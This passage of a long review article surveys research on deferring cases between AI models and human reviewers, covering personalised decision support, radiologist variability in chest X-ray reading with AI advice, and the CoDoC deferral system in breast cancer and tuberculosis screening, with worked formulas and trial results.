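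The benefit is even smaller when a site can't choose who is on duty. If the five workers took equal shifts and each was equally accurate on every kind of passage, the gain formula gives 2.6 points, or about 8 passages in 300. All of that gain would come from letting the 77% accurate model decide during Worker 5's shifts.

That policy is cheap to set up. By a standard calculation (5% significance, 80% power), the site needs about 90 passages with known answers to show that someone who is right 64% of the time is worse than the model. At $5 an answer, that costs $450, compared with $2,000 to fit the two-reviewer site's tailored policy. If Worker 5 covers for Worker 2 and the system keeps deferring everything, accuracy still falls to 64%, 13 points below the model's. But the site has only one setting per person to keep up to date.

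Worker 2 can't label everything, so the system can't always choose the best person. Gao and colleagues suggest raising the cost that the system assigns to a popular worker's time. The system then sends some cases to less accurate colleagues, starting with the cases where the loss is smallest. Knowing who is good at what becomes more useful under this limit, because the site has to decide which cases most need its best worker.

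Workers may also differ because some have information that the model lacks. Gao and Yin (2025), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give the example of loan officers who visit applicants and learn things that never enter the records. They simulated three officers, one of whom sought outside information more often than the other two. Personalised routing did significantly better than the alternatives when the system's assumptions about each officer were right. When the simulated workers were all alike, personalised and pooled routing performed similarly. Their test with real answers reused the same five annotators, so it adds no evidence about other people, and again no annotator was replaced.

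### Choosing what help a person sees

In other experiments, a person makes every decision and the system personalises the help they get. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a new user. For each case, it estimates how likely the user is to make an error with each form of support, such as no help or a model's prediction. It usually picks the form with the lowest estimated error, but an adjustment makes it sometimes try forms it has used less. After the user answers, it updates the estimate. The better of its two versions looks up the most similar earlier cases and averages the user's errors on them.

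Modiste compares one person's accuracy under different conditions, while deferral compares a person's accuracy with the model's. If Modiste chooses badly, the person can still ignore the advice or work out the answer unaided, but a case wrongly withheld under deferral never reaches the reviewer. Modiste also gets a new answer from the person on every case, while a deferral policy gets one only on the cases it defers.

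The researchers tested Modiste with 80 paid participants, who each judged either 100 images or 60 multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose those numbers so that participants could finish in 20 to 40 minutes. At the two-reviewer site, which handles 400 cases a month, 100 cases would take about a week. Modiste also needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was right.

In the image task, 30 participants identified five kinds of animal with no help, a model's prediction or the consensus of other people. The better version of Modiste led to significantly fewer errors over the last ten images than any fixed form of support. It also beat a population-wide policy, which took a majority vote of ten policies learned from earlier participants. However, each group had only five people. The researchers had also created the need for different kinds of help by corrupting the images so that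 people could recognise birds unaided but would do better with the model for deer and cats and with the consensus for horses and frogs.

That pattern was the same for everyone, so a well-fitted shared policy could have learned it. Modiste's lead may therefore come more from how the pooled policy was built than from differences between people. In simulations based on pilot participants, the better version of Modiste had an error rate 8 points above the best achievable, compared with 15 points for the population-wide policy. Modiste's other version was 19 points above, so personalising did not help when the learning method was poor.

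The question task relied on natural differences between people. Fifty participants answered questions on biology, computer science, US foreign policy and elementary mathematics, with or without answers from a language model. Both versions of Modiste led to better results than working alone, but neither did better on average than always showing the model's answers. Most participants did better with those answers, although Modiste learned to hide them on mathematics questions from some participants who were strong in that subject. The model was a version of GPT-3.5 that was weak at mathematics. Current models are much stronger, so repeating the study would probably show even less room for personalisation.

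Bhatt and colleagues tested each policy only on the person it had learned from, so these gains, too, were measured without the mismatch that can arise when a policy fitted to one person is used with another. A newcomer would start with an untrained policy, which avoids that mismatch but repeats the learning period.

A 2026 report by Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes two larger studies that compared adaptive help with fixed help. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran them with 316 and 964 participants, who chose exercise prescriptions for fictitious patients. The system adjusted its help to each person's skill, their enjoyment of analytical thinking and the AI's confidence. When the researchers trained it to maximise accuracy, participants made significantly better decisions than with fixed recommendations and explanations. But the fixed help ignored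 both the person and the case, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from adapting to the person. The report mentions no test in which participants received help tailored to someone else.

### People given the policy meant for others

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, came closer to testing a mismatch with real participants. Participants had 20 minutes to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. The researchers divided them into overreliers, who tended to accept wrong AI suggestions, and everyone else. They classified participants using two early questions with deliberately wrong suggestions, a method that had put 92% of people in the right group in a first experiment.

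In the second experiment, with 526 people, the system then gave each participant one of four kinds of assistance. Some got the policy designed for their own group, and others got the other group's policy. The rest saw either a suggestion before every answer, which is common practice, or a random mixture. The table shows accuracy relative to the AI's, in percentage points.

| Assistance | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
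|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for their own group | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Policy for the other group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Suggestion before every answer | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mixture | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Personalisation had no significant effect overall. Overreliers did 6 points better with their own policy than with either the other group's policy or the usual practice. For the other participants, the differences between policies were small enough to be due to chance.

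The overreliers' policy hid the AI's suggestion when the AI was uncertain, and the other group did well with it too. The table suggests that giving it to everyone would have produced an average of nearly +6, compared with +4 for personalisation. The other group was also faster with it, taking 40 seconds per puzzle rather than the 51 they took with their own policy. A single well-chosen policy might therefore have removed the need to classify anyone. This policy would probably help less in practice, because the experiment treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its suggestion was wrong, and real confidence scores are much less reliable.

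The first experiment showed participants a mixture of assistance for ten minutes before changing the policy, while the second changed it after about six. This timing seems to have affected how people used the AI. In the first experiment, participants who were not overreliers accepted wrong suggestions 22% of the time, whichever policy came next. In the second, they did so 41% of the time under their own group's policy and 18% of the time under the random mixture. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that early assistance shapes the strategy people settle on. A site that changes its policy can therefore make a reviewer's profile out of date.

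*Too Much of the Same* (2026) raises a similar concern about deferral. When one class of case is much more common than another, a policy can fill a reviewer's queue with cases of the same class, which may change how accurately the reviewer judges them. Replaying the five annotators' recorded answers can't reveal this effect, because the annotators had not worked through a queue selected by the policy.

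### A shared policy tested on new people

The clearest test of complete replacement used a shared policy. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to decide when to show people a model's advice. They used data from participants in earlier studies and aimed to reduce an average person's errors. They then tested the policy on 545 new participants, who each classified either 20 noisy images or 20 possibly fraudulent emails. Participants could get advice on at most 6 or 14 of the items, depending on their group.

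Half the participants received advice when the policy chose to show it, and the others decided for themselves when to ask. On images, accuracy was 80% with the policy and 77% with self-selection, a significant difference. On emails, it was 82% and 83%, with no clear difference. Letting people ask also adapts to individuals, and it requires no record of their past errors.

On emails, people followed advice 96% of the time when they had requested it and 85% of the time when they had not. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if the model's answer had been final whenever the policy showed it. This hypothetical form of deferral would have been 82% accurate on images, which is significantly better than self-selection, and 85% accurate on emails, which is not a significant improvement. The study didn't compare either arrangement with an individually fitted policy,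 so it doesn't show whether tailoring would have helped these participants further.

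## How much 140 radiologists differ, and how well it can be measured

A chest X-ray experiment shows in detail how much professional reviewers differ. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 radiologists read the X-rays of 324 Stanford patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as a rib fracture or an enlarged heart. They could see an AI model's own probabilities in only some of the readings.

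Of these radiologists, 107 worked for companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. Each read 60 patients' scans once, half of them with the AI. The other 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. Each read 60 patients' scans under all four combinations of with or without the AI and with or without the patient's clinical history, waiting at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again. Five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital also judged every patient, and their average probability served as the correct answer, so an error in this experiment means a disagreement with those five experts.

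### Accuracy without AI

Without AI, the radiologists' sensitivity (the share of findings they detected when present) ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%, and their specificity ranged from 81.5% to 99.2%. The middle half of the radiologists spanned 15.3 percentage points in sensitivity and 4.0 in specificity. These unaided differences are the relevant ones for deferral because the optimal rule compares the model's accuracy with that of a reviewer who decides alone.

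Radiologists differ much more in sensitivity than in specificity, but most findings are rare. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), who ran the experiment, report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that 13 of the findings were present 4.3% of the time on average. At that rate, a finding is present in 43 of every 1,000 judgments. The least sensitive radiologist would miss 34 of them and the most sensitive would miss 3, a difference of 31 errors. In the other 957 judgments, the least specific radiologist would raise 177 false alarms and the most specific 8, a difference of 169. The difference in false alarms is more than five times the difference in misses. A deferral policy that ignored specificity would therefore overlook most of the difference in harm between radiologists, unless a miss did more than five times as much harm as a false alarm.

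Radiologists also differ in caution, which is easier to correct than skill. Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probabilities with their recommendations for follow-up, and estimated how bad the radiologist considered a false alarm relative to a miss. For two broad findings, the middle half of these estimates ran from 0.27 to 1.26. A radiologist at 0.27 recommends follow-up once the probability passes 21%, while one at 1.26 waits until it passes 56%. A clinic could remove this difference by agreeing on a cutoff, without fitting a deferral policy to individual radiologists. Differences in skill would remain, because the radiologists also varied widely in AUROC, which does not depend on their cutoffs.

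### The effect of AI advice

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of advice by the change in a radiologist's error, meaning the gap between the radiologist's probability and the experts' average on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average error ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced it by up to 1.4 points for some radiologists and increased it by up to 1.3 points for others. On the general question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

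These figures help a clinic decide which radiologists should see the AI's predictions, but they aren't enough to decide who should receive a case. A radiologist who is more accurate than the model but easily misled by it should get the case without the prediction. If a radiologist benefits greatly from the predictions but is less accurate than the model alone even with them, the model should decide.

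Radiologists also differ in how they use advice in ordinary practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Chance probably explains part of the most extreme rates, since the radiologists read only about 250 scans each on average and the AI flagged only some of those. They also rejected fewer flagged clots over time, from 30% at first to 12% by the second year, so a profile of how someone uses advice may not stay accurate for long.

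### Luck in the measurements

Measured differences between reviewers tend to exceed the true ones because every score includes some luck. Most of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment read only 30 patients without AI. Across the 13 findings with a known average frequency, that makes 390 judgments, of which about 17 involve a finding that is present. If every radiologist truly detected 60% of findings, scores based on 17 findings would still have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the middle half would span about 16 points. The published span is no wider, at 15.3 points, but it should mostly reflect real differences because Yu and colleagues list sensitivity among the measures they had already adjusted for chance.

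Luck can also create a false pattern, known as reversion to the mean. Suppose every radiologist has a true error of 10 points, with or without AI. When they read a set of cases without AI, some happen to have an error of 12 and others 8. When they read the same cases again with AI, that luck doesn't repeat, and both groups have an error of 10. The AI then appears to have helped the weaker group by 2 points and harmed the stronger group by 2, although it had no effect on either.

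Yu and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be when they tested whether radiologists with higher unaided error benefited more from AI. When they calculated unaided error and benefit from the same cases, the slope was 0.357 and highly significant, so each extra point of unaided error seemed to add about a third of a point of benefit.

The algebra explains why. Write $u^*$ and $a^*$ for a radiologist's true error without and with AI, and $e$ for the luck in the unaided measurement. The slope calculated from the same cases is

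$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u^*-a^*,\,u^*)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(u^*)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Luck adds to the slope's numerator because an unlucky reading raises both the unaided error and the apparent benefit. If the true benefit is unrelated to unaided error, their covariance is zero and the slope equals the share of the measured variance that comes from luck.

Split sampling removes the extra term from the numerator by using different patients for the two measurements. For each patient, the researchers used the radiologist's unaided reading only to calculate the benefit from AI, and they measured the radiologist's unaided error on the other patients. The slope was still positive but no longer significant. Among the radiologists with the lowest unaided error, the apparent harm from AI fell from 1.1 points to 0.3, which is small enough to be chance.

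Weaker radiologists may still gain more than stronger ones, despite that result. A standard correction for noise raised the same-case slope from 0.309 to 0.357, which implies that luck made up about 13% of the variance in measured error. Luck alone would then produce a slope of about 0.13, so part of the uncorrected slope may reflect a real relationship that the study was too small to confirm.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) supports this reading. It included all 227 radiologists who have now taken part in the experiment and used similar split sampling. Lower unaided accuracy predicted a larger gain from AI, but the result just missed significance (p = 0.052). It became significant when Martin also accounted for calibration, meaning how closely each radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower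 gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI than equally well-calibrated colleagues, and those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues. Neither result was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, so the relationship seems real but weak.

Reversion to the mean is also why a clinic should fit a tailored policy on one set of readings and estimate its gain on another.

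### Shrinking a score towards the average

Yu and colleagues adjusted each radiologist's scores with a method called empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls a score towards the group average. The pull is stronger when the score rests on less evidence. If $\tilde a_i$ is the radiologist's measured accuracy and $\bar a$ is the group average, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat a_i=\lambda_i\,\tilde a_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,\bar a,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

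Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard error of the radiologist's score, and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of true accuracy across the group. The researchers estimate $\sigma_0^2$ by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured scores.

Suppose a group's measured sensitivities average 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points (a variance of 225). If sampling noise accounts for 125 of that variance, the true variance is 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points). The table shows the estimated sensitivity of a radiologist who detects 45% of findings, for both a short test and a longer one.

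| Findings detected | Measured sensitivity | Weight on own score | Adjusted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 45% | 0.45 | 59% |
| 36 of 80 | 45% | 0.76 | 51% |

If a model detects 55% of the same findings and raises as many false alarms as the radiologist, it looks better than the radiologist on the raw score after either test. On the adjusted score, the radiologist looks better after the short test and the model looks better after the long one. The short test does not provide enough evidence to treat this radiologist as much worse than the rest of the group.

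Shrinkage moves gradually from a shared policy to a tailored one. A newcomer with no record gets the shared policy, because their own results have zero weight. As their record grows, the policy depends more on those results. Shrinkage starts from colleagues' results, whereas the method in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* starts without that information.

A long record is expensive when findings are rare. To see 50 examples of a finding that occurs in 4.3% of cases, a radiologist would have to read about 1,160 ordinary X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues paid roughly $10 per patient, so this would cost about $11,600. The readings would also provide data on every other finding, and a clinic could reduce the cost by selecting old X-rays known to show the finding. Even so, measuring one radiologist could cost much more than the $2,000 assumed for the two-reviewer site.

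### Credentials as a substitute for a record

A clinic could avoid most of this expense if a radiologist's background predicted how much AI would help them. Yu and colleagues tested whether years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools predicted this in the 136 radiologists for whom they had the information. They fitted a model to half of these radiologists, used it to predict which of the others would benefit more from AI, and then swapped the halves.

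The predictions did not identify which radiologists benefited more from AI. Radiologists with the higher predicted benefit improved by 0.07 points on average, and those with the lower predicted benefit improved by 0.09. When the researchers instead divided the radiologists by their estimated actual benefit, one half improved by 0.47 points and the other got worse by 0.36. The radiologists therefore did respond differently to AI, but their credentials did not predict how, even when the researchers tested each characteristic separately.

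This experiment therefore doesn't support a rule such as "show the AI's predictions only to junior staff". It is weaker evidence about deferral, because the researchers tested whether credentials predict how much radiologists benefit from the AI's advice, not whether they predict unaided accuracy on each finding. Chest specialists might still read chest X-rays better than other radiologists. A clinic that wants to defer more cases to specialists should first check that they are more accurate on those cases.

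Measured performance was a better guide than credentials. Yu and colleagues measured error with and without AI on separate cases, and found that radiologists with lower error without AI also had lower error with it, both overall and for 12 of the 15 findings. The exceptions were atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), pneumothorax (air around a lung) and shoulder fracture. Skill in one set of cases therefore usually carried over to another, which tailoring requires. For those three findings, the experiment offers little reason to trust a radiologist's individual score.

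### A deferral policy for the average radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues used data from all 227 radiologists to decide whether each case should go to the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They focused on two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities in the central part of the chest.

The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on these findings by AUROC. When radiologists could see its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when it was uncertain.

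To explain this, the researchers estimated how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment. Let $p$ be the probability that a radiologist reports after seeing the prediction. The model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\,\ell_{\text{AI}}+d\,\ell_{\text{own}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{own}}$ is the log odds of the finding given what the radiologist has seen, and $\ell_{\text{AI}}$ is the strength of the AI's evidence on the same scale. Ideally, $b$ and $d$ would both equal 1, and $\ell_{\text{AI}}$ would count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own information. The estimates were 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$. Evidence from the AI that should have multiplied the odds of a finding by 10 therefore multiplied them by only 1.8.

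A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still adjusts their belief in the right direction, but not far enough. The researchers prove that seeing the prediction never makes such a radiologist worse off if they weigh their own evidence correctly. The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Both look at the same X-ray, so if a faint shadow has already made the radiologist suspicious and the AI's prediction reflects the same shadow, the radiologist may count it twice.

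Because of these mistakes, having a radiologist decide with AI advice is the best option in few cases. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its advice improves the radiologist's answer, but the AI alone does better and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist usually does better without seeing its prediction.

The researchers then chose the cheapest option at each level of the AI's prediction, $s$. The cost of option $\tau$ is

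$$m\,V_\tau(s)+C_\tau,$$

where $V_\tau(s)$ is the expected harm from errors, measured in missed findings, and $m$ is the cost of one miss in dollars. $C_\tau$ is $10 if a radiologist reads the case and zero if the AI decides alone. At $m=\$100$, consulting a radiologist pays only if it prevents the equivalent of at least 10 misses per 100 patients. At $m=\$1{,}000$, preventing one is enough. For airspace opacity, the best policy gives almost every case to the AI when a miss costs less than $100. When a miss costs so much that the radiologist's time hardly matters, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without AI advice.

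An unaided radiologist takes 2.8 minutes per patient and makes errors equivalent to about 12.4 missed opacities per 100 patients. The policy that minimises errors brings that number down and also saves $4.90 of the radiologist's time per patient. This policy is shared because it depends only on the AI's prediction and uses the average performance of all the radiologists.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated $b$ and $d$ separately for each radiologist and shrank the results towards the average. The individual weights varied but centred close to the pooled values and led to similar conclusions, so the typical pattern of mistakes does not come from averaging very different people. In the same data, 48% of radiologists did better with AI advice, but this is weak evidence of individual differences because about half would appear to improve by chance if advice had no effect on anyone. The researchers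 estimated how each radiologist uses advice but did not fit a separate deferral policy to each one, so they did not measure how much tailoring would add.

Another analysis of the experiment shows why that is difficult. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) decided that there were too few readings per radiologist to train individual policies, so they pooled the radiologists into a single "meta-expert". The AI was right on 92.0% of judgments and the pooled radiologists on 91.9%. A policy that chose between the two did no better than the AI alone.

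When Sun and colleagues added the option of radiologists with AI advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the result that advised radiologists are rarely the best choice. The policy did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, so the best option would have to differ sharply from one finding to the next. Advice had a small average effect in the other analyses, so such a large gain needs confirmation in another experiment. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger datasets, but they had to simulate the advised radiologists' answers.

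### Individual differences compared with differences between cases

Yu and colleagues conclude that a "one-size-fits-all approach" to AI assistance is inadequate. They recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI on representative cases before deciding whether to provide it. Their evidence supports this recommendation when the AI gives advice, since the radiologists responded differently and their credentials didn't predict how.

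But the same study found that the AI's effect varied much more between cases than between radiologists. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts', seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. Seeing it increased their error by 6.6 points when the AI was off by 60 to 80 points, and by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. The average effect on individual radiologists ranged only from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. The policy from Agarwal and colleagues uses the AI's confidence, which a clinic can see even though it can't know in advance how wrong the AI is. This helps explain how the policy can achieve large gains without knowing who is on duty.

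The potential gain from tailoring depends partly on where the AI ranks among the radiologists. For a rough estimate, suppose radiologists share the work equally and their true accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which matches the spread in specificity. If the AI outperforms 78% of them, the gain formula gives 0.4 percentage points, or about 4 fewer errors per 1,000 judgments. Most radiologists should then leave the decision to the AI, and tailoring only identifies the minority who should not.

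The AI's rank among the radiologists is also uncertain because it depends on the reference standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five experts' answers with the average judgment of the other participants, the AI outperformed only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. If the AI outperforms 45% of them, the possible gain in the same rough calculation rises to 1.0 percentage point, or 10 errors per 1,000. A clinic's decision about tailoring could therefore change with its choice of standard, even if the radiologists and the AI stayed the same. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so that choice is hard to avoid.

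The AI's rank also varies by finding. It outperformed 42% of the radiologists on edema (fluid in the lungs) and 89% on atelectasis. A clinic trying tailoring would have more to gain on edema, where the AI is close to the middle of the group. On atelectasis, nearly everyone should leave the decision to the AI, and radiologists' individual records also predicted their later performance poorly. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, and a more accurate one would leave less to gain from tailoring.

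## Breast cancer and tuberculosis screening

Radiologists in screening programmes read thousands of scans a year, most from healthy people, so letting an AI model decide some cases can save a lot of work. CoDoC, the best-known deferral system for screening, sets its deferral policy for the whole site, so its results show how much a site can gain without knowing which radiologist is on duty.

An earlier paper, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), examined diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Doctors misjudged whether a patient needed a specialist in about 5.5% of cases, and an AI model did so in about 4%. Dividing the images between the doctors and the model cut the error rate to about 3.5%.

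The researchers divided the images by training one network to predict the doctors' chance of error on each image and another to predict the model's. The model took the images where its predicted advantage was largest, and doctors took the rest. Some of the improvement came from second opinions, because the total number of human readings stayed the same. If the model took half the images, two doctors instead of one could read each remaining image.

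The model made no errors on the 44% of images ranked as most suitable for it. Doctors had the lower chance of error on only about 5% of images. Raghu and colleagues averaged the doctors' answers, so the policy was the same for every doctor. The results were much better when the researchers ranked images by actual error rates, which a clinic could not know in advance. Better predictions of human error could therefore be valuable, but they did not test whether predictions about individual doctors would help.

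### How CoDoC decides which cases to defer

CoDoC learns from the AI model's score, the clinical opinion and the true outcome of each past case, and does not use the image. The clinical opinion can come from one radiologist or from a procedure such as two readings followed by arbitration.

Write $z$ for the model's score, $o$ for the clinical opinion and $y$ for the truth, with 1 meaning disease and 0 meaning no disease. Working alone, the model reports disease when $z$ reaches a cutoff $\theta$. The site chooses a weight $\lambda$ for sensitivity, and specificity gets the weight $1-\lambda$. The advantage of deferring at score $z$ is then

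$$A(z)=\begin{cases}\lambda\,p(z,o{=}1\mid y{=}1)-(1-\lambda)\,p(z,o{=}1\mid y{=}0) & \text{if } z<\theta,\\[4pt](1-\lambda)\,p(z,o{=}0\mid y{=}0)-\lambda\,p(z,o{=}0\mid y{=}1) & \text{if } z\ge\theta.\end{cases}$$

Below the cutoff, the model would classify the case as healthy, so a clinician can change the result only by reporting disease. The first term counts the cancers the clinician would catch, and the second counts the false alarms they would add. Above the cutoff, the clinician can change the result only by ruling out disease, which removes some false alarms but misses some cancers. CoDoC defers wherever $A(z)$ is positive.

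Suppose that a narrow band of scores just below the cutoff contains 2% of all cancers and 1% of all healthy women. Clinicians catch half of those cancers and wrongly suspect cancer in a tenth of those healthy women. With equal weights, the advantage of deferring is $0.5\times 0.01-0.5\times 0.001=0.0045$, so CoDoC defers to the clinicians. Another band, at the bottom of the scale, contains 0.1% of cancers and 40% of healthy women. If clinicians catch half of those cancers and wrongly suspect cancer in 3% of those healthy women, the advantage is $0.5\times 0.0005-0.5\times 0.012=-0.00575$, so CoDoC uses the model's result.

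CoDoC smooths the distributions before calculating the advantage, so that the curve crosses zero at definite points, and it chooses the amount of smoothing on a separate set of cases. A simpler method would try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that worked best on past cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues point out that many pairs can do equally well on a small set of cases, with no way to tell which will work on new patients (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022). The two methods gave nearly identical results with large sets of past cases, but smoothing did better with small ones.

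CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged because a hospital usually can't alter it. Regulation, intellectual property and limits on data sharing can all force a hospital to use a product as supplied. CoDoC needs only the product's scores, so it works with models from different companies, but it misses the possible gains from training the model and the deferral policy together.

### The British breast screening result

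In the United Kingdom, two readers (the people who interpret the scans) examine each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from two English screening centres. They fitted the policy to 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used another 48,586 cases to choose between versions of it. The test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months.

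The table shows CoDoC at settings that favour fewer false alarms.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In the main published result, CoDoC with double reading produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, at the same false-negative rate. The table implies a smaller reduction of about a fifth, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%. CoDoC also cut human readings by 66%, from 2.1 per case to 0.7.

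The researchers also describe deferral to a single reader as more accurate than double reading, with only 15% of one reader's workload. That claim needs more caution because CoDoC detected 64.4% of cancers at this setting, compared with 67.6% for double reading, a difference of about 13 of the 414 women with cancer. The researchers treated two results as equivalent if they differed by no more than 5 percentage points, which is a large margin when the errors are missed cancers.

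CoDoC also adjusted to some differences between patients. It deferred more cases for women over 70, for whom the model raised many more false alarms than the reader, even though age was not among CoDoC's inputs. Using only the model's scores, CoDoC recovered much of the model's lost specificity in that group but still did not match the reader.

### New readers and a new hospital

CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader in the British test who had contributed no cases to the training set. The average gains were 5.4 points in sensitivity (95% interval 2.5 to 8.2) and 0.9 points in specificity (0.6 to 1.1). Dvijotham and colleagues note that these gains required no "per-reader personalisation".

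This is the most direct evidence that a site-level policy can still work after the staff change. But all the readers worked in the same national programme, so they probably had similar training and followed similar rules. The researchers also did not compare the policy with ones fitted to each reader, so tailoring might have achieved more.

The deferral policy needed new data when it moved to a US screening centre, where women were screened every year instead of every three years and a single radiologist read the images with the help of three-dimensional scans. The diagnostic model had not been trained on patients from this centre, and its accuracy fell. The researchers refitted the policy on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, using half to train it and half to choose between versions.

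With the new policy, CoDoC could either detect 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologists or clear 3.2 points more of the healthy women, while roughly halving the number of readings the radiologists had to do. The interval for the gain in detection was wide, from 0.4 to 13.2 points. The experiment shows that refitting can work at a new site, but not that the British policy would have worked there unchanged.

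The researchers say that even 40 local cases were enough to improve on both the model and the radiologists. At this centre's cancer rate of 1.6%, 40 ordinary cases would contain less than one cancer on average, so either the sample included extra cancers or the figure counts only cancers. Finding 40 cancers at that rate would require screening about 2,500 women. Dvijotham and Cemgil call a few hundred examples typical, but a few hundred consecutive mammograms may therefore not be enough.

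### Tuberculosis and the limits of deferral

In tuberculosis screening, a chest X-ray helps decide who needs a laboratory sputum test. Dvijotham and colleagues used records of 23,954 people from three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half to fit the policies and half to test them. Three radiologists had read the X-rays, and five commercial AI products had scored them.

The radiologists flagged 89.4% of people with tuberculosis and cleared 62.4% of those without it. The table compares each product with and without CoDoC.

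| AI product | Flagged, alone | Cleared, alone | Flagged, with CoDoC | Cleared, with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 62.5% | 89.3% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 62.7% | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 67.9% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 69.1% | 91.8% | 71.7% |

For the first three products, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with little change in how many people with tuberculosis it flagged. It sent about one case in three or four to a radiologist. For the two strongest products, CoDoC cleared more people but also missed more tuberculosis, and the researchers found no real improvement over the AI alone.

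They then tested whether a better deferral policy could have helped those two products. They allowed up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and fitted the policy directly to the test cases, an unfair advantage that should give the best possible result. Deferral still added almost nothing. In terms of the gain formula, the radiologists as a group beat the AI at hardly any scores.

This ceiling applies only to policies that use the AI's score and the radiologists' pooled answers. One of the three radiologists might have been better than the AI on some cases, which pooling would hide. But a site can use the test as a cheap first check. If even a policy fitted to the test cases can't improve on the AI, the site has reason to look for an unusually strong radiologist before paying for anyone's tailored policy.

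### Who sets the threshold in current practice

The large mammography trials use AI more cautiously than CoDoC would. In Sweden's MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI determined whether a second radiologist read it too. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a risk score from 1 to 10, which the manufacturer calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one.

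That cutoff was the same for every radiologist. The only rule that depended on the reader barred those with two years' experience or less from reading alone, which excluded at most one of the 16. This rule was based on credentials and required no record of anyone's errors.

The fixed cutoff worked well. Lång and colleagues reported 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final analysis of more than 105,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 with double reading.

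Individual radiologists had more freedom in Germany's PRAIM study, where they could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer that marked some mammograms as normal and warned them if they had dismissed a highly suspicious one. But Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, explain that the thresholds came from past German screening data. The developers set them to mark about 60% of examinations as normal and to trigger a warning on 1.5%.

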